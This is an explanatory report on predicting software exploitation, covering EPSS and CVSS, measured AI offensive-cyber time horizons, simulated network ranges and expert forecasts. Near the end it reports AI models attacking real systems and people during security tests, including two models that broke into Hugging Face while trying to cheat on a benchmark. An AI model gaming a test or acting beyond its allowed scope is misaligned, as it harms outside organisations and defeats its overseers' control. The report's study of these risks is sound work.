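| Efficiency | 250 / 4,000 = 6.25% | 300 / 375 = 80% |
| Effort | 4,000 / 10,000 = 40% | 375 / 10,000 = 3.75% |

Picking 4,000 flaws at random would catch about 200 exploited ones, so the severity rule catches only 50 more than chance. The prediction rule catches more than the severity rule with less than a tenth of the work, but it still misses 200 exploited flaws. Coverage is not very informative without the other two numbers, because a rule that flags every flaw has perfect coverage.

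### Why severity is a poor guide

Many companies patch every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. When Jacobs and colleagues tested this rule on attacks from December 2022, it covered 82 percent of the exploited flaws but flagged 58 percent of all published ones. About 6 percent of the flaws it flagged were exploited, compared with 4 percent expected from choosing flaws at random.

The basic CVSS score leaves out most of what makes an attacker choose a flaw, such as how many people use the program and whether exploit code is available. In *Beyond Heuristics* (2010), Bozorgi, Saul and colleagues also doubted that its fixed formula could fit many kinds of flaw. The version they examined rated exploitability by multiplying three numbers. One was 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on how complex the attack was, and they could find no clear reason for those values.

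CVSS is also too coarse for ranking, since it allows only 101 different scores. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a team that could examine 5 percent of the flaws published in most of 2025, or 1,919 of them. Only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, so the team would have had to choose the other 1,678 from 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Scores also depend on who assigns them. One flaw from December 2025 received a 9.9 from one provider and later an 8.8 from the US government's vulnerability database.

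### Early models predicted exploit code

Bozorgi and colleagues trained a classifier on flaws disclosed between 1991 and 2007. They described each flaw with 93,578 features, most of which recorded whether a certain word appeared in a certain part of its report. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the best flat boundary it can find. It was right about 90 percent of the time on a sample split almost evenly between flaws with and without exploits.

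That result is less impressive as a forecast of attacks. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited if exploit code existed or was rumoured to exist, which was true of 73 percent of their labelled flaws. The classifier gave the most weight to the time since the report was last edited. Editors are likely to update a report when an exploit appears, so the classifier may partly have been detecting exploits that already existed. It did less well at predicting timing. Its predictions of whether an exploit would appear within two days of disclosure were right 78 percent of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right 65 percent.

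Dumitraș (2015) reports that his team repeated the experiment, using Twitter in place of some sources that no longer existed, but could not reproduce the original performance. He attributed this to two changes since 2007: researchers published exploit code in more scattered places, and a smaller share of flaws had exploits.

*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș, 2015) described a classifier that used Twitter posts about each flaw to detect real attacks. It could recognise active exploits a few days earlier than a commercial security product. This is valuable to defenders, but the warning comes after the attacks have begun.

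*Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) went back to predicting exploit code, but counted only *functional* exploits, which achieve the flaw's full effect rather than just crashing the program. Many public proofs of concept only trigger a crash, so their existence is weak evidence that anyone will develop a functional exploit. The paper therefore analysed the proof-of-concept code itself, including its structure and complexity, along with technical articles about the flaw.

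Thirty days after disclosure, their model could cover 60 percent of the flaws that got functional exploits with an efficiency of 86 percent. The next best model, a retrained version of the Twitter classifier, had an efficiency of 49 percent. CVSS's exploitability rating did not exceed 19 percent efficiency at any threshold.

The model ranked flaws much less accurately on the day they were disclosed. On average, it ranked a flaw that never got an exploit above 44 percent of the flaws that did. Ten days later, after more articles and code had appeared, that figure had fallen to 14 percent.

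Suciu and colleagues also tested the model on 15 flaws that the security company FireEye had marked as urgent in December 2020. The day before FireEye published its list, the model ranked an average of only 4 percent of comparable unexploited flaws above them. But exploits for at least 11 of the 15 had been available for months by then, so the model's rankings on the days when the flaws became public are a fairer measure of foresight. On those days, an average of 31 percent of comparable flaws ranked above them, compared with 51 percent for CVSS.

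Training such models is difficult because some of the labels in the data are wrong. A flaw with no known exploit may get one next year, or someone may be keeping an exploit for it secret. Suciu and colleagues left the most recent year of flaws out of the training data to reduce the first problem, called right-censoring. They also showed that gaps in particular sources can make predictions worse. When they hid every exploit for one common type of website flaw, efficiency at 80 percent coverage fell from 83 to 58 percent. A correction to the training method brought it back up to 75 percent.

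### How EPSS works

EPSS, the most widely used of these models, predicts whether a vulnerability will be attacked rather than whether exploit code for it will appear. The original research was presented in 2019. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores for free.

| Version | Daily scores began | Inputs | Event predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 | an attack within a year of publication |
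| 2 | March 2022 | 1,164 | an attack in the next 30 days |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | same |
| 4 | March 2025 | not stated | same |
| 5 | June 2026 | not stated | same |

The designers made version 1 simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. They switched to a 30-day window because companies usually plan their patching about a month ahead.

Jacobs and colleagues describe version 3 in most detail. The record of attacks came from four organisations, Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, whose sensors look for known attack patterns in network traffic. Failed attempts count too, so a score of 0.05 means a 5 percent chance that at least one sensor will record an attempt within 30 days, not a 5 percent chance of a break-in at a particular company.

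Most of the 1,477 inputs are yes-or-no facts. They include 1,096 labels for vendors, 188 for types of weakness and 147 for phrases such as "remote attacker". Others record the flaw's age, how often people have mentioned it on Twitter, whether exploit code is public, and whether it is on CISA's KEV list. As a group, the inputs about public exploit code had the most influence on the scores.

The model combines these inputs with *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree sorts flaws into groups with a series of questions, such as whether Metasploit includes an exploit and whether Microsoft makes the program, and gives each group an estimate. The software builds one tree, then adds another to correct the first one's errors. Version 3 repeats this for 65 rounds. The trees can capture combinations that a simple formula would miss, such as public exploit code mattering more for some vendors than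 for others. FIRST recalculates every score daily, so a score can jump the day after somebody publishes an exploit.

The table compares versions 3 and 4 with other rules, using attacks recorded in the following 30 days. The efficiency figures marked "about" follow from the other published numbers.

| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher, 2022 | 82% | about 6% | 58% |
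| EPSS 3 at 0.088 or higher, 2022 | 82% | about 46% | 7.3% |
| EPSS 3 at 0.36 or higher, 2022 | 68% | 79% | 3.5% |
| CISA's KEV list, 2022 | 5.9% | 53% | 0.5% |
| CVSS 7 or higher, 2025 | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| EPSS 4 at similar coverage, 2025 | about 75% | 47% | 6% |

EPSS requires about an eighth of the work that CVSS does for the same coverage. EPSS's developers ran these tests, and the 2025 figures come from Empirical Security, the company that now develops it.

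Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162 for version 3 and call it very low. Because exploitation is rare, that score needs to be compared with a baseline. Attackers tried to exploit about 4 percent of all published flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4 percent chance would have scored about 0.039. Version 3's error was roughly 60 percent lower.

### Foreseeing attacks or recognising them

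These results are good partly because attackers keep attacking the same flaws. The sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws between July 2016 and December 2022, and on nearly 8,000 in December 2022 alone. Most of the flaws attacked that month must therefore have been attacked before. A rule that flagged every flaw the sensors had recorded in November might have done very well, but Jacobs and colleagues do not compare EPSS with such a rule. Predicting the first attacks on a new flaw is harder.

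Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, looked up the EPSS scores that flaws had before CISA listed them as exploited. She selected 90 flaws with CVSS scores of at least 9 that CISA had added between March 2023 and July 2024. Of the 57 that dated from 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before listing, mostly below 10 percent. Another six scored around 36 percent and jumped the day after listing. Over two-thirds of all 250 flaws that CISA added in that period scored below 36 percent just before listing. Parla concluded that EPSS seems to trail exploitation rather than predict it.

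EPSS did better on the older flaws, giving all but two of them high scores before CISA listed them. But some of those scores were not forecasts either. Another security company saw widespread attacks on a flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program, in late 2020. EPSS gave that flaw a 90 percent chance of being exploited from March 2023, and CISA listed it in May 2024.

The model's designers would expect some of these misses. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FIRST answers complaints about individual scores by discussing models in general, which it admits is "probably less satisfying". If 1,000 flaws each have a 2 percent chance of being exploited, attackers can be expected to exploit about 20, and all 20 will look like failures of the model afterwards. Version 3's test results imply that about 2,500 of the flaws attacked in December 2022 scored below 0.36. Because Parla started from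 exploited flaws, her study can measure coverage but can't show whether the probabilities were wrong.

Her results are still a problem for defenders. At the same threshold, version 3 covered 68 percent of the flaws in its developers' test but only about a third of those that CISA was about to list. One likely reason is that the sensors mostly pick up mass attacks over networks, and only those for which someone has written a detection rule. They can easily miss a spy who uses a new flaw on a few chosen victims, which may be the kind of attack that gets a flaw onto CISA's list.

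Security vendors have reported similar delays since then. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* examines 22 flaws on CISA's list and finds that the median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before. Some of that increase is automatic, because being on the list is one of the model's inputs. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) reports that EPSS gave the earlier signal for 17 percent of listed flaws in one period and 24 percent in the next.

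Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a fairer test. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, dropped any flaw that CISA had already listed, and checked which of the rest CISA listed over the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, the top 5 percent by EPSS contained 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, whereas a random 5 percent would contain 2 on average. The top 5 percent by CVSS contained 5, and could have contained at most 9 if the team had broken ties differently.

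EPSS scores therefore help predict which flaws CISA will list, though attacks on some of the 16 may already have started when the scores were taken. Twenty-one of the 40 were in neither group. CISA had listed another 92 flaws from the same months before the 30 days were up, so the test excluded about 70 percent of the listings.

### Opaque inputs and a backward-looking metric

CERT/CC (2022) at Carnegie Mellon University published a critique of EPSS on its blog. myseq (2022) summarizes the objections as the opacity of the model and the origins of its data. Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores because companies own some of the attack data. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) still criticizes EPSS because outsiders do not know exactly what goes into the scores.

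In December 2021, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of Java software, on a huge scale. Parla reports that its EPSS score nevertheless fell by more than 30 points when somebody withdrew the Metasploit exploit, then recovered about 25 days later when the exploit returned. The flaw had not changed, and new versions of the exploit kept appearing on GitHub in the meantime. The score came from EPSS version 2, but later versions also rely on exploit code. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploit testing, points out that EPSS counts such code without checking that it works.

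In May 2025 researchers at NIST and CISA proposed a metric for the past instead of the future. It is called LEV, for Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, and estimates the chance that attackers have already used a flaw. In simplified form, it combines the EPSS scores p₁, p₂ and so on from successive 30-day periods:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A flaw that scored 5 percent in each of 12 months gets a LEV probability of 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. This could help find flaws missing from lists such as CISA's. But the formula assumes that each month is independent of the others. If attackers have ignored a flaw for eleven months because hardly anyone uses the program, they will probably ignore it in the twelfth, and the true chance is well below 46 percent. Any errors in the EPSS scores also carry over into LEV.

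### Whether AI has made the models worse

Anthropic recommended EPSS in an April 2026 guide to defending against faster, AI-assisted attacks. Roytman's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* quotes the guide's advice to patch everything on CISA's list and then "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest." Roytman helped create EPSS, so he is not a neutral judge. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, critics answered that the model depends on old data and is already obsolete when attackers can write exploits in minutes.

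A surge in new flaws can lower a model's efficiency even if its error rate stays the same. In the earlier example, the prediction rule wrongly flags 75 of the 9,500 unexploited flaws. If 10,000 more flaws are added that nobody exploits, the rule wrongly flags about 154 at the same error rate. Coverage stays at 60 percent, but efficiency drops from 80 to 66 percent. This is a realistic worry, because new disclosures have grown much faster than early exploitation. Gamblin and Leverett (2026) reported in June, in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, that disclosures so far that year were 46 percent above FIRST's original forecast, and they revised their full-year projection to about 66,000.

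Faster exploit writing could make the signals these models use less predictive. Public exploit code is informative because people write it for only some flaws. If AI systems wrote it for nearly every patch, it would be a weak predictor of which flaws attackers will choose. Other inputs, such as the number of articles about a flaw, take days to build up, and the first attacks may come sooner.

There is little direct evidence that this has happened yet. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated their test on flaws published in the first three months of 2026. Of the 11 that CISA later listed, EPSS caught 3 and CVSS caught 4, though the CVSS count could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken. That looks like a decline for EPSS, but 11 cases are too few to tell. Even if EPSS could still catch 40 percent of such flaws, as in 2025, it would catch 3 or fewer out of 11 about 30 percent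 of the time.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 4, 2026, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Version 3 scored 0.779 in 2022, apparently on the same measure. The lower scores in 2026 do not prove that the models have become worse, because the later test used different sources of attack data and attackers were trying a smaller share of all flaws, which makes a high score harder to reach.

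Even before the surge, these models needed regular retraining. Empirical Security acknowledged that the accuracy of EPSS version 3 had slipped slightly in two years, and Suciu and colleagues had to retrain their model every six months. To get a clear answer about AI, someone would have to score one fixed version of EPSS every month, on new flaws only, using attack data from sources other than the model's own sensors.

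### Flaws that no model has seen before

EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE number, so it cannot predict zero-day attacks, and zero-days make up most of the exploited flaws in Google's count. Version 1 could score an undisclosed flaw, because anyone could type its details into the spreadsheet, but the designers gave this up for accuracy. AI tools may also find many flaws that never get a CVE number.

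A new class of attack is a more basic problem. The trees learn from what happened to similar past flaws. Version 3 gave a vendor or a type of weakness its own label only if it appeared in at least ten vulnerabilities, so the first flaw of a new type would have gone into a general category for uncommon weaknesses. The sensors would probably also have missed attacks on it, since nobody would have written a rule to detect them.

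Some established attacks are just as hard to capture in EPSS's data. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a 2022 flaw in the remote keys of certain cars. A thief who uses it stands next to the car with a radio, far from the sensors, so the flaw's score would probably stay low however many cars were stolen.

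## AI systems tested as attackers

EPSS is trained on past attacks, so it gives little warning when attackers acquire a new kind of tool. When that tool is an AI model, researchers can get earlier warning by testing it directly. They give the model a computer, a prepared target and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and record whether it succeeds. The results describe the best attacks the model can manage, but adversaries may do much less with it.

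### How to measure a time horizon

An AI system's *cyber time horizon* is the length of the security tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. Security researchers borrowed the method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had used it for software engineering tasks.

Researchers collect tasks of many lengths and either time experts on them or ask experts how long they would take. They run the model on every task and fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

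P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^k]

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon.

Suppose the curve that best fits an invented model has h = 60 and k = 1.

| Task length for an expert | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
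| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 20% |

This model's horizon is an hour at a 50 percent success rate but 15 minutes at 80 percent, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

To measure progress, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If one model has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a model released ten months later has one of 240 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

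### AISI's longest tasks became too easy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of models' time horizons at 8 months as of November 2025 and at 4.7 months as of February 2026, counting from late 2024. Horizons would grow almost threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

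AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Sonnet was not the strongest model of its time at security, but even if that task length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached only about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview, which AISI first reported on that month, later succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

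They managed this under AISI's tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). The cap keeps results comparable between models, but the models can do more than these results show. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires some failures. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so for a model that almost never fails, a horizon of two days might fit the data about as well as one of two weeks.

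Six long tasks are also a small sample. If a model could do 80 percent of all eight-hour security tasks, a tester who picked six at random would have about a one in four chance of picking six it could do.

The human completion times are another weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. If experts overestimated how long those six take, the trend would look steeper than it is, because only recent models can do the long tasks. Leaving out any one model changed AISI's estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on the choice of models. But this check can't detect errors in the task times, because they affect every model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software tasks,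 which is better support for the trend.

### Other estimates of the doubling time

In a paper he called a rough research note, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks ranging in length from half a second to 25 hours. In 2026, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

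| Study | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | previous five years | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

Three of the five doubling times are close to five months, but the agreement is partly accidental. Peters's estimate is based on five years of models, while Lyptus found a doubling time almost twice as long over seven years and got close to five months only when it started from 2024. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* reports that the newest models in the Lyptus study were above both of the study's trend lines.

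The horizons agree much less. In mid-2025, Peters's best models had a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every five months, it would have been less than 20 minutes by February 2026, yet Lyptus measured about three hours for two models from that month. The studies used different tasks and estimates of human time. Peters later acknowledged that his time estimates had relied heavily on AI, that he had given each model only one attempt, and that all his longer tasks were *capture-the-flag* challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden text. Combining one study's doubling time with the other's horizon would produce a meaningless forecast.

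The token budget can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The increase is nearly two doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, explains that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. Retrying helps even with the same token budget, since a model with a 50 percent chance at a task will succeed 75 percent of the time if it gets a second attempt after a failure. Some of the gain therefore came from retrying, though AISI also found that recent models improve a lot with bigger budgets.

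### Breaking into whole networks

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks on which a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

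| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AISI team that built the test had measured every earlier jump but still underestimated the next one. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

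The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Herley's argument that criminals cannot afford to put effort into each victim depends on skilled labour being expensive. At $168 per attempt, a gang that succeeded against one company in a thousand would spend $168,000 on computing per success, which one large ransom could cover.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The twelve successes were all on the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but not how many other networks it could break into.

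AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. OpenAI defines this as the ability to exploit new flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, concludes more cautiously that the model could threaten real systems but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two assessments may differ mainly in what they count as hardened, since Zero Energy follows many recommended defence practices but was only one network.

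### How soon others catch up

OpenAI and Anthropic can block hacking requests and ban users. They couldn't do either if they released a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and run. Defenders therefore have until such *open-weight* models match the best closed ones to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model released four months earlier, and on cyber ranges like one released almost seven months earlier. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did less well on the ranges but cost $1.19.

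In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks on networks.

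Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leading American models managed to run their own code in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Defenders also can't use the delay measured in mid-2026 to predict when an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI had compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the large jumps began.

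### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have had no defenders to notice an intruder and shut down the machine it is using, as staff at a real company might, so a model that sets off an alarm there faces no consequences. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 52 percent on avoiding detection, up from 51. A model that sets off alarms can still do harm if it finishes before anyone responds, and a typical intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases had two weeks to act.

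The tester also chooses the target, so the AI system doesn't have to find victims worth attacking, and the tests don't require it to collect the money. Herley saw both tasks as major obstacles for criminals.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, GPT-6 Astra had by the autumn of 2026 scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws from its training data, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the lower score better indicates how it would do against a newly disclosed flaw.

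### Evidence from real systems and real users

The research organisation RAND tested people and AI agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges. In its first study, participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

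The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but the second test included no novices. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and stepped in when a process hung. They also saw one model save time by building on what another had already done to the target, so a tester who doesn't reset the target between runs may overrate the model that runs later.

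In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the software for the programming language OCaml, warned that a rumour of a flaw may now be enough for attackers. He reported that a website received probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers had shared the patch for discussion (Willison 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Developers would normally expect to have a few days. He also said that his own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

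His experiment is stronger evidence than the probes, because automated scanners try common flaws on websites all day and a few probes at the right moment could be a coincidence. An agent that needs only a hint undermines the usual practice of discussing a fix among developers before releasing it. Such agents might also explain part of the recent rise in attacks on flaws that already have a patch.

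In 2026, models under test also broke into systems that were not part of any test. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly using basic methods. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests.

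The most serious known case came in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that nobody should have been surprised, because models had already found new flaws in real software and taken over simulated networks. That is a fair reading of the benchmarks, but it isn't a forecast, because Epoch AI published it the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort, so defenders made a difference that AISI's ranges could not have measured.

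These incidents prove that the ability carries over to at least some real systems, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of real systems that models attacked without getting in.

Attackers were already using AI agents before the jumps of 2026. Peters cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 targets in 2025, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In another case that year, someone with little skill used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. Peters had measured a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes that summer. A short horizon evidently does not prevent such attacks when a person picks the targets and corrects the agent when it fails.

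Wider use of AI in attacks came later. Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. On November 3, he still found no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

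The NCSC added that these attackers used no new weaknesses and gained no new abilities from their tools. Criminals were using AI to make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, while the best models could break into a well-secured test network. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced manual ones, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks does not prove an equal rise in the total.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

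Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate how much damage a given level of AI ability would cause. Their models, built at the research organisation SaferAI, cover nine kinds of attack. Each combines four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

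The chance of success is estimated by splitting the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An invented ransomware example has three steps.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of locking the files, once spread | 50% | 50% |
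| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $270 million |

The figures without AI come from past cases and threat reports, which an expert reviews. For the figures with AI, the researchers used scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked nine experts, in effect, how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a certain difficulty. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure called a *Delphi study*. A computer then drew a value for every factor from an expert's ranges, calculated the harm, and repeated this many times. The combined results for all the experts gave a spread of possible harm.

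The AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more.

The least reliable step is estimating the number of attackers and attempts from a benchmark score, because a score on hacking puzzles contains almost no information about how many people will decide to become extortionists. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Even perfect AI could raise the 5 percent chance of success in the example only twentyfold, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The number of groups has no such limit, so an expert who expects 1,500 groups instead of 150 will estimate ten times as much harm.

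The human experts also covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two, the language models gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities, with less uncertainty. The estimates for those eight scenarios may therefore be too low and their ranges too narrow.

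Benchmarks also become too easy to measure further progress. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82 percent of a set of Cybench challenges at the first attempt. Once models solve them all, a risk model based on Cybench will give the same estimate for every later system, even if that system is much better at breaking into networks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

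## Expert forecasts and how they scored

The experts who advised Murray and colleagues estimated quantities that nobody measures, such as how many attacks a gang attempts each year. Other forecasters have answered questions that had a set date and an outcome anyone could check. One large group predicted scores on Cybench, a benchmark that Murray and colleagues also used.

### The Cybench forecast

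In a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on Cybench and four other AI benchmarks by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve them. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

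| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The Cybench forecast was the worst of the five. Epoch AI's analyst guessed at two reasons, based on the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents stressed how hard the challenges were and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

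The starting score was also out of date. The US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know this when they wrote the survey. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45, they would have forecast 72 percent and halved the error.

The same problem affected *UK Ransomware forecasts*, a 2025 exercise in which forecasters considered whether an AI would reach 30 percent on Cybench by August. The exercise gave 22.5 percent as the best score so far, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 35 percent in 2024. Several forecasters noticed that the public leaderboard was rarely updated.

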